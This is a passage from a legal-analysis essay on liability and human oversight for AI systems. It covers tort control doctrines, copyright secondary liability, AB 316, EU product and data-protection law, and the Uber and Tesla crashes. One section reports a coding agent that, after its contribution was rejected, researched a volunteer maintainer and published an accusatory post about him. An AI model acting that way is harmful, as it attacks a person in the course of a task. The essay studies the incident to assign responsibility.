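On that comparison, the officer's powers may not amount to retained control. Cuéllar quotes an older decision under which a hirer may keep the right to inspect the work, stop it, make suggestions and even prescribe alterations without taking on a duty to the contractor's workers. These are roughly the officer's powers, and, as in agency law, they concern the result and not the method. The agency head does have retained control, because she can change how the system weighs evidence. If she told it to favour claimants' own doctors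 and it then discounted a better-informed specialist, she would have contributed affirmatively to the mistake.

However, the comparison overlooks that the officer has to sign each refusal, whereas Caltrans did not have to approve each swing of the boom. A court could ask whether she signed carelessly, and it would not need the doctrine of retained control to do so.

The court's reasons for protecting hirers also apply only partly to AI. One reason is workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays injured employees without proof of fault and in return shields their employer from most lawsuits. Hooker's widow had received these benefits. The hirer has usually paid for the insurance through the contract price, and the court thought it unfair for the hirer to owe more than the contractor whose carelessness caused the accident. AI developers provide no such insurance to patients misdiagnosed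 by their systems or pedestrians hit by driverless cars.

Writing for the court, Cuéllar accepts that hirers may owe a duty to unrelated third parties on the basis of retained control alone. He notes that when a contractor injures a bystander, courts have preferred to put the loss on whoever the work was meant to benefit. Most people harmed by an AI system are bystanders. The affirmative-contribution requirement mostly concerns people other than bystanders, so the standard that applies to most people harmed by AI is closer to one based on control.

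This standard is limited. Cuéllar mentions third parties only in passing, because neither case involved one. The duty is only one of reasonable care, so an injured bystander would still have to prove that the hirer handled its control carelessly and that this caused the harm. The rule, as Brown quotes it from the Restatement of Torts, covers "physical harm". A driverless car can cause that, but a wrongly refused benefit usually costs the claimant money, which is often harder to recover in negligence.

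The other main reason for protecting hirers is that the contractor normally knows the job better. The court wants to discourage hirers from interfering because their requirements might make the work more dangerous. This argument is somewhat persuasive for capable AI systems. A rule that encouraged doctors to intervene more would not help patients if the doctors, like the physicians in the dermatology study, introduced more errors than they corrected.

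The court presumes that the contractor has good incentives as well as expertise. A contractor pays higher insurance premiums after an accident and often knows its workers personally. An AI system may have the expertise, but it pays no premiums and nobody can sue it. The presumption makes more sense if we treat the developer as the contractor, because the developer is a company that can be made to pay damages.

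If so, what each company knew matters, because California recognises a second exception to the hirer's protection, for concealed hazards. A hirer that knows or should know of a danger the contractor could not reasonably discover keeps its duty unless it discloses the danger. An agency that knew its archive was full of bad scans and did not tell the developer would fall under this exception. With AI, the developer is often the one that knows of the danger, for example that its system misreads scanned measurements. The exception doesn't cover that case, but its reasoning still applies, because a company can't safely hand over responsibility to someone who lacks the critical information.

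The rule about promises could matter even more to organisations that advertise human oversight. Suppose the developer leaves out an automatic check because the agency has promised that an officer will read every file, and the agency then gives her two and a half minutes for each. The agency has led the developer to rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist, which looks like an affirmative contribution as well as a failure to use its control. Ineffective review can therefore be worse than no review, because other people may remove their own precautions in reliance on it.

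### Control and contribution in copyright

Copyright law treats control and contribution as separate grounds for holding one party liable for another's infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Vicarious liability requires that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, but not that the defendant knew about it. Courts have used this rule against the owners of venues where musicians performed songs without permission. Contributory liability depends on the defendant's own conduct. Until 2026, lower courts generally required that the defendant knew of the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

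Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, on grounds of both control and contribution. In 2013 and 2014 they sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reports that Cox gave subscribers thirteen strikes. In those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable on both grounds and awarded $1 billion.

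The vicarious copyright claim failed on appeal for lack of profit, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. Control was easier to establish, since according to Ochoa most courts find it if the defendant could have terminated the infringer's access. In *Sandoval*, however, the right to stop the work did not count as control. Control therefore requires much less power in copyright law than in the tort law applied in *Sandoval*. Copyright courts can accept this lower standard because the profit requirement excludes many defendants who meet it.

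The contributory claim reached the US Supreme Court, which rejected it unanimously on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Cox had done neither, and it was not enough that Cox kept serving some customers knowing they would probably infringe again.

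Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out too many other claims. She would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, and would have let courts infer intent from what a provider knew. But she thought Cox knew too little to be liable, because it could tell that somebody on a household's connection was likely to infringe but not who. The infringer might have been a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

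Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder loses contact with it after the sale, but an internet provider has a continuing relationship with each customer and can end it. The objection is a good one and applies more strongly to most AI developers, who run the system themselves and can often see what a particular user is doing. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, also accuse the majority of distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent".

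Sotomayor took her test for aiding and abetting from a terrorism case. A member of ISIS killed a man named Alassaf at a nightclub in Turkey, and his family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for helping ISIS recruit and raise money. The statute covers anyone who aids and abets such an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The Supreme Court read this to require "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The family's complaint that the companies did little to keep ISIS off their platforms did not meet that standard, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

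Together, these decisions protect companies that have the power to stop a wrong and know in general that wrongs occur. The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies when their users produce infringing material. Plaintiffs can still claim vicarious liability, but a developer that charges a flat monthly fee can argue, as Cox did, that it does not profit directly from the infringement.

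Like an employer's vicarious liability, all of these rules make one party liable for another's wrong. A user who asks for an infringing picture can be the wrongdoer, but if an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, there may be no other wrongdoer. The injured person would then have to show that the supervisor or developer was directly at fault, or rely on a rule that does not require fault.

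### Two newer rules for software

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.law, still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Legislators clarified these points in a late amendment, according to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025).

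AB 316 removes one defense, but an injured person still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. If the agency tested its system thoroughly, monitored it and could not have foreseen a particular mistake, it can argue that in its defense.

Courts will find it hard to separate the banned argument from the permitted ones, because the same fact can support both. The fact that the system acted without the defendant's instruction is not a defence by itself, but it may be good evidence that the defendant could not have foreseen what happened. It may also support an argument like Qualcomm's, that the defendant owed no duty because it did nothing to induce the harmful act. AB 316 does not mention duty, so courts will have to decide whether to treat that argument as the banned defence under another name. They probably should if the defendant relies only on the system's independence.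 Otherwise deployers could treat software as an independent contractor and benefit from a rule that assumes the contractor is a company that can be held responsible.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, including AI systems. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

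Manufacturers have long been able to escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. This defence makes less sense for software, which the manufacturer can change every week, than for a kettle. The new directive therefore withdraws it if the defect comes from something within the "manufacturer's control", which covers software updates and the lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises a change to the product, or if it can merely supply updates.

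Suppose an insulin pump's dosing software starts to misread a worn sensor a year after the sale. If the maker could have sent out a correction and did not, it cannot escape liability by showing that the pump worked properly when it left the factory. The maker's ability to act is enough to keep it responsible, whereas Qualcomm's unused authority did not make it responsible. The difference is easier to accept because the maker both designed the software and kept control over it. The directive also covers later contributors by treating anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and puts it back on the market, as the manufacturer of the modified product.

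The directive barely addresses human supervisors. It mainly imposes liability on manufacturers and the businesses that import or distribute their products, so a hospital that only uses an AI system is not liable under it. It also covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. Someone wrongly refused a benefit could not use it to recover the lost income.

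### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The coding agent that Yao discusses is a useful test because its operator had complete authority over it but says he hardly used that authority. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted that kind of contribution to come from people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) reports that the agent researched him and published a post that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and included claims he disputes.

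The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the explanation given by the operator, who called the project a social experiment. He had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he did not order the attack or read it before it went online.

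The operator may not be telling the truth. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without instructions or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Any standard would hold the operator responsible if he ordered the post, but the case is difficult if the agent acted without his instructions or approval.

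Even then, he had much more control than the benefits officer has. He could decide how the agent worked and accept or reject its results, so he had retained control in Cuéllar's sense. He exercised that control when he told the agent to publish, and to deal with critics without consulting him. The second instruction resembles the hirer's ban on barricades, because it ruled out the precaution most likely to have prevented the harm. A contribution-based standard therefore doesn't clear him. Although he describes his involvement as "five to ten word replies", one short instruction can shape everything an agent does afterwards.

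The operator's responsibility for the agent's tone is less certain. A file that set the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down" and a description of it as a "scientific programming God". If the operator wrote those lines, he helped to induce the attack. But the agent could edit the file, and he says he doesn't know when some of the lines appeared. If the agent added them, he contributed only by letting it rewrite its own instructions and not checking what it wrote.

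If California law applied, AB 316 would stop him from arguing simply that the agent had acted by itself. He could still argue that he could not have foreseen a personal attack. It helps him that the file told the agent, in cruder words, not to be obnoxious, and that Shambaugh himself describes the incident as the first of its kind. Later operators who give an agent a combative personality, a blog and no supervision will not be able to rely on that novelty, because this incident has made the risk known.

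Shambaugh would face other obstacles. The Restatement's rule on retained control covers physical harm, and the EU directive does not cover damage to reputation. He would probably have to sue for defamation, which requires, among other things, a false statement of fact. The copyright tests would not help him even by analogy, because the operator doesn't seem to have profited from the post and there was no other wrongdoer for the operator to assist.

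The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared. When the agent told him about the angry reaction, he replied that it should act more professionally. The post stayed online even after the agent published an apology. During those days he was in a similar position to Caltrans, whose staff knew what the crane operators were doing and could have stopped it. Caltrans owed Hooker's widow nothing, largely because workers' compensation had already paid her. Shambaugh was a bystander with no such insurance, so the court's reasons for excusing Caltrans do not apply to the operator.

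## When failing to intervene counts as contributing

The operator who left his coding agent running for six days did almost nothing about the post while it stayed online. Under a contribution-based standard, he is responsible for those six days only if doing nothing can count as contributing.

People often talk as if failing to intervene can count as contributing. A parent who stops feeding a baby contributes to its death. But everyone else also failed to feed the baby, so the idea needs limits. Legal responsibility for failing to act generally depends on whether the person had a duty to act, could have acted, and would have prevented the harm by acting. Common-law courts impose no general duty to rescue strangers, so a passer-by usually has no duty to save a drowning swimmer, but a lifeguard at work does. A supervisor also has a duty because of her job, whereas Frankfurt's Black had no job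 that required him to stop Jones, even if he could have.

The benefits officer belongs in this discussion even though signing a refusal is an act, because her mistake is failing to read the file before she signs. Signing refusals is her job, so a court must compare what happened with what would have happened if she had read the file first. If she would have signed anyway, her carelessness made no difference to the claimant.

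### Whether omissions are causes

In *Causation by Omission* (2005), the philosopher Sarah McGrath describes Barry, who promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't. The plant dies, and it seems natural to say Barry's failure killed it. But the plant would also have lived if the King of Norway had watered it, and nobody thinks the king killed it.

David Lewis held, roughly, that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. He accepted that this makes a huge number of omissions causes, including the king's, and thought that people have no reason to mention most of them. Helen Beebee denied that omissions are causes in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004). On her view, causation is a relation between events, and an omission is the absence of an event, so Barry's failure can help explain the plant's death without causing it. Phil Dowe similarly calls such cases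 "quasi-causation".

Jonathan Schaffer replies that this rules out too much. In many guns, pulling the trigger removes a catch that was holding back a spring. The gun fires because the catch is no longer there, so if absences cause nothing, it is hard to explain how pulling the trigger causes the shot.

McGrath's own solution is that an omission is a cause only if the person was supposed to act. On this view, Barry's omission is a cause and the king's is not, and the officer's would be a cause too. But this creates a problem for anyone who hoped to choose between control and contribution. If the officer counts as contributing to a wrong refusal *because* she had a duty to stop it, her contribution is not a separate reason to hold her responsible. The contribution-based standard then becomes a control-based one that also requires a duty to act and evidence that using the control would have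 worked.

The two camps disagree less in practice than they seem to. The legal philosopher Michael Moore denies that omissions are causes but still thinks people can be responsible for harm they failed to prevent, usually to a lesser degree. He and Lewis would both ask whether the claimant would have got her benefits if the officer had read the file.

### Three hundred errors in a thousand

Often nobody can tell whether careful review would have caught the error in a particular file. Suppose that careful review would catch 30 per cent of the AI system's errors, and that the officer reviews nothing. Over the years she signs 1,000 wrong refusals, each of which costs the claimant $10,000. Careful review would have stopped about 300 of them, so her failure to review caused about $3 million of harm.

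One of the 1,000 claimants now sues. In an ordinary negligence case he must show that careful review would more likely than not have saved him. The chance is 30 per cent, so he loses, and so do the other 999. The officer has done $3 million of harm and nobody can make her or her employer pay for any of it.

The rule can also make the defendant pay too much. If careful review would catch 60 per cent of the errors, every claimant can show that it would probably have caught the error in his case. The defendant then owes money for all 1,000 refusals, including the 400 or so that a careful officer would have missed. The last column of the table shows an alternative rule, under which each claimant is paid for the lost chance that review would have caught the error.

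| Errors careful review would catch | Harm done by not reviewing | Paid under the ordinary rule | Paid for lost chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8 million | $10 million | $8 million |
| 60% | $6 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 45% | $4.5 million | $0 | $4.5 million |
| 30% | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |
| 5% | $0.5 million | $0 | $0.5 million |

As a system improves, it may stop making the mistakes that a person would easily spot, leaving the ones that are harder to see. A reviewer can then catch a smaller share of the mistakes. Once that share drops below half, there is no liability under the ordinary rule, even though review could still prevent a lot of harm.

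Carelessness also becomes harder to prove as errors become rarer and harder to catch. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that people ought to take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose reading a file costs $5 of effort and a wrong draft costs the claimant $10,000. If one draft in 50 is wrong and reading catches 30 per cent of errors, reading saves claimants 0.02 × 0.3 × $10,000, or $60 a file, and an officer who doesn't bother is plainly careless. If one draft in 5,000 is wrong and reading catches 5 per cent of errors, it saves 10 cents. Skipping it is then reasonable, so the few claimants harmed by errors have no careless reviewer to sue. The agency should probably still check a sample to find out whether the system has got worse.

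These results depend on treating all the errors alike. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 are obvious, like the refusal that overlooks the top sheet, and careful review would catch 96 per cent of them. The other 750 are like the misread measurement on page 340, and review would catch 8 per cent. The average is still 30 per cent (240 plus 60 out of 1,000). But each of the 250 claimants can now show that review would almost certainly have helped, so together they recover $2.5 million under the ordinary rule, close to the $3 million of harm. Evidence about which kinds of error people catch would therefore solve much of the problem without any change in the law.

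The outcome also depends on whose omission the claimant complains about. If the officer would catch 30 per cent of errors in two and a half minutes and 70 per cent in 25 minutes, a claim against her for not reading fails. A claim that the agency should have given her 25 minutes could succeed, because she would probably have caught the mistake in that time.

### Lost chances and shifted burdens

Some courts do award damages for lost chances, mainly in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor had carelessly failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival, so he would probably have died anyway. The state's highest court upheld an award of 37.5 per cent of the full $875,000 in damages, or $328,125. England's highest court had rejected this approach by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott*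 (2005), in which a delayed diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent.

Under this approach, the officer's 1,000 claimants would each get $3,000. The total equals the harm, but every individual payment is wrong, since about 700 people get money for a loss that review would not have prevented and the other 300 get less than a third of what they are owed. Few people would sue over $3,000, so the claimants would have to sue as a group. Judges also worry that almost any careless act lowers somebody's chances of something, and the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medicine. That worry is weaker here because the officer made the same omission 1,000 times and the agency could measure how often review works, whereas estimates of one patient's prospects are rough.

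Courts can instead shift the burden of proof. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is a close analogy to missing oversight of an AI system. A father and his young son drowned in a California hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw how they died, and a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. The California Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths, because the hotel's failure to provide one had left the family without evidence.

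If the benefits agency had to prove that review would not have helped, it could use the 30 per cent figure to show that review would probably have missed any given error, and it would win all 1,000 cases. Shifting the burden helps claimants only if nobody knows the figure, because an agency that has never tested its reviewers would then lose. This gives agencies a good reason to run tests, for example with planted errors. Once the figure is known, paying claimants for lost chances works better. Under either rule, the court should ask what a competent reviewer with adequate time would have caught, so that an agency can't reduce what it owes by making its reviewers worse.

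### Three people who did not look

Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. According to the US accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators found that she was streaming a video on her phone. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

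Vasquez had a duty to act, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. But Uber had made her the last safeguard. It had switched off the car's factory emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and its own software waited a second before braking hard, partly so the driver could take over. Tests and simulations suggested that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB also found that Uber had the tools to monitor its drivers but did not use them properly.

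Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so Vasquez was punished for not watching the road without a finding on whether watching it would have prevented the death.

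In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to consider the driver and the manufacturer together. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. According to the pre-trial ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided or lessened the crash by doing his job as a driver. His part in the crash was more than an omission, because he had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's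 45-mile-per-hour limit on that road.

Tesla also failed to act. The car detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the steering feature was for highways, but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In three months the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

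Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom held that his admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee, who had already settled with the victims, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*). If McGee had sued Tesla and the jury had divided responsibility the same way, he would have recovered nothing in most states.

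Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car made in 2019 could have prevented the results of such reckless driving, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others. The federal appeals court for Florida has not yet ruled.

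The jury's percentages would not help the claimants in the 1,000-error example, because a third of the fault is not the same as a one-in-three chance of having made a difference. The jurors could divide responsibility only after finding that Tesla's failings helped cause the crash, and a claimant who cannot prove causation does not get to that step.

Of the three cases, *Mata v. Avianca* most resembles signing a draft without reading it. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief that cited them. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023) reports that LoDuca swore he had played no part in the research. He contributed almost nothing except his signature, which let the brief reach the court.

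Judge Kevin Castel wrote in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that court rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He ordered the two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who had filed decisions invented by ChatGPT, and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author. Castel did not need to find that the invented decisions had harmed the client, whose case failed because he had sued too late. But the penalty was for more than a failure to check. According to Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' deliberate avoidance of the truth and their misleading statements to him. He said that the case would have looked quite different if they had owned up early.

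A glance at the road would probably have been enough in the two crashes, and looking up the cited cases in a legal database would have been enough in *Mata*. Courts have readily blamed people who missed what almost anyone would have seen. These cases offer much less guidance about an officer whose most careful reading would miss seven in ten errors.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Porter and colleagues applied to the Uber crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in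 such conditions.

In the benefits example, if the public blames the officer for the harm from all 1,000 wrong refusals, it blames her for about 700 that careful reading would not have stopped. The excess blame is harder to measure in Vasquez's case, because she probably would have changed the outcome by paying attention. LoDuca was hardly in a moral crumple zone, since he could easily have checked the brief and no employer's quota seems to have stopped him.

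Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. This fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, although the experiment cannot establish how the blame should have been divided.

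Research at Delft University of Technology comes closer to showing that people blame drivers too much. David Abbink, a professor there, describes it in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). Participants in simulation studies held the driver responsible even when they knew that doing so was unreasonable. Abbink thinks that people underestimate how much automation reduces a driver's ability to intervene, and that a driver without enough time to regain control should not be held responsible for the crash.

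The participants may have been more consistent than they sound. "The driver is responsible" can mean that watching the road is the driver's job, even if the driver could not have avoided a particular crash. A better experiment would ask separately what the driver's duty was, how much blame the driver deserves and who should pay.

The *Benavides* jurors had a more exact question to answer, and they heard evidence about the manufacturer's design choices as well as the driver's mistakes. They still put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla entirely. Two trials with such different facts can't show how juries generally behave. But the *Benavides* jury at least had the manufacturer before it as a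 defendant, whereas the court that sentenced Vasquez had only the driver.

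## Human oversight in data protection and AI law

The courts in the Uber, Tesla and ChatGPT cases judged failures to intervene after they had happened. European data protection and AI law specifies in advance when organisations need a person to oversee a system and what that person must be able to do. The two main statutes have different requirements, so the benefits agency could comply with one and break the other.

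### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of disability benefits, for example, has legal effects. The article allows these automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards.

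The officer's signature alone would not take her 200 daily decisions outside the article. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

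Authority is a test of control, and influence on the result is close to a test of contribution. The officer has authority, but she can't consider all the relevant data in a file of several hundred pages in two and a half minutes, so most of her 198 unchanged decisions are probably solely automated in the regulators' sense. She is still in the loop as Baum and Laux define it, because no decision takes effect without her.

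Taken literally, "actual influence" has the same flaw as the entropy measure, because an expert who rightly agrees with every draft would fail the test. The guidelines' reference to considering the relevant data suggests a more sensible reading, because the expert considers the data, unlike the hurried officer.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender received a woman's score and turned her down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

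In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refused loan in almost every case. The EU judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. They also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

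The court considered whose work settled the result rather than who had the last word. Judge Lin's reasoning about Workday was similar. A court that took the same approach to the benefits agency could point out that the officer accepts 99 drafts in 100. But an approval rate alone can't show how carefully she reviewed them, and the ruling doesn't define how much reliance counts as "strongly". A loan officer who studies the whole application and then sensibly gives the score the most weight might also be drawing strongly on it, so the ruling may apply more broadly here than the regulators' guidelines do.

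In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a similar explanation identified the measurement a benefits system had relied on, the claimant might spot the misreading on page 340 that the officer had missed.

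### A reform still under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two "Digital Omnibus" packages to simplify the EU's digital laws, including one that would amend the GDPR. The proposal reworded Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also specified that a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

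EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors the EU's own institutions, also objected. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle that the court had recognised.

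National governments largely took their side. An April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and moves the point about contracts to a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage. The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged. The reform might make little difference to the officer in any case. A June draft of the governments' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes both the Commission's wording of Article 22 and their own, and neither defines human involvement.

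### The AI Act's test of informed control

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

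- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

This is a test of informed control, and it doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual outputs, let alone improve them. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, and they argue that Article 14 requires a structurally different role. Article 14 does require approval for one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

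Article 26 adds duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

The drafting system could pass Article 14 even though the officer barely reads the files. She can reject any draft, the agency head can switch the system off, and the developer could warn both that it misreads scanned measurements. The daily quota is the agency's decision, not a design flaw. The American directive on autonomous weapons has the same limitation because it too mainly governs what equipment allows people to do.

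Article 26 poses a greater legal risk to the agency. The agency has given the officer authority and perhaps training, but hardly the necessary support if support includes time. The article does not mention time, but a court would have good reason to read the duty as including it, because an officer who cannot get through the file can make little use of her competence.

No court will apply these duties for some time, because the Parliament and the Council agreed in May to postpone their original start date of August 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

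### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely than either EU statute. They apply to many private businesses, but not to public agencies, and cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business falls under these rules if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, the reviewer must:

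- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Suppose a lender hired the officer to sign loan refusals at the same speed. She would have the authority and might know how to interpret the drafts, but she would not analyse the other relevant information, so the lender would be using automated decision-making technology. That is lawful in California, but the lender would have to notify applicants beforehand, explain on request how it had used the technology, and in most cases let them opt out or appeal to a human.

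The requirement to review and analyse applies to the work a reviewer does, not to the reviewer's influence on the outcome. An expert who agrees with every correct draft can therefore meet it, but an officer who decides by flipping a coin does not. Regulators can check compliance using evidence such as how long a reviewer kept each file open.

### The officer under each rule

The differences matter most when an agency tries to improve the officer's job. The table compares her present job with two alternatives. In one, the system issues 180 drafts a day without her and she spends 25 minutes on each of the other 20. In the other, the agency employs ten officers so that an officer can spend 25 minutes on each file. In the last column, she works for a lender instead.

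| Arrangement | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | California's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
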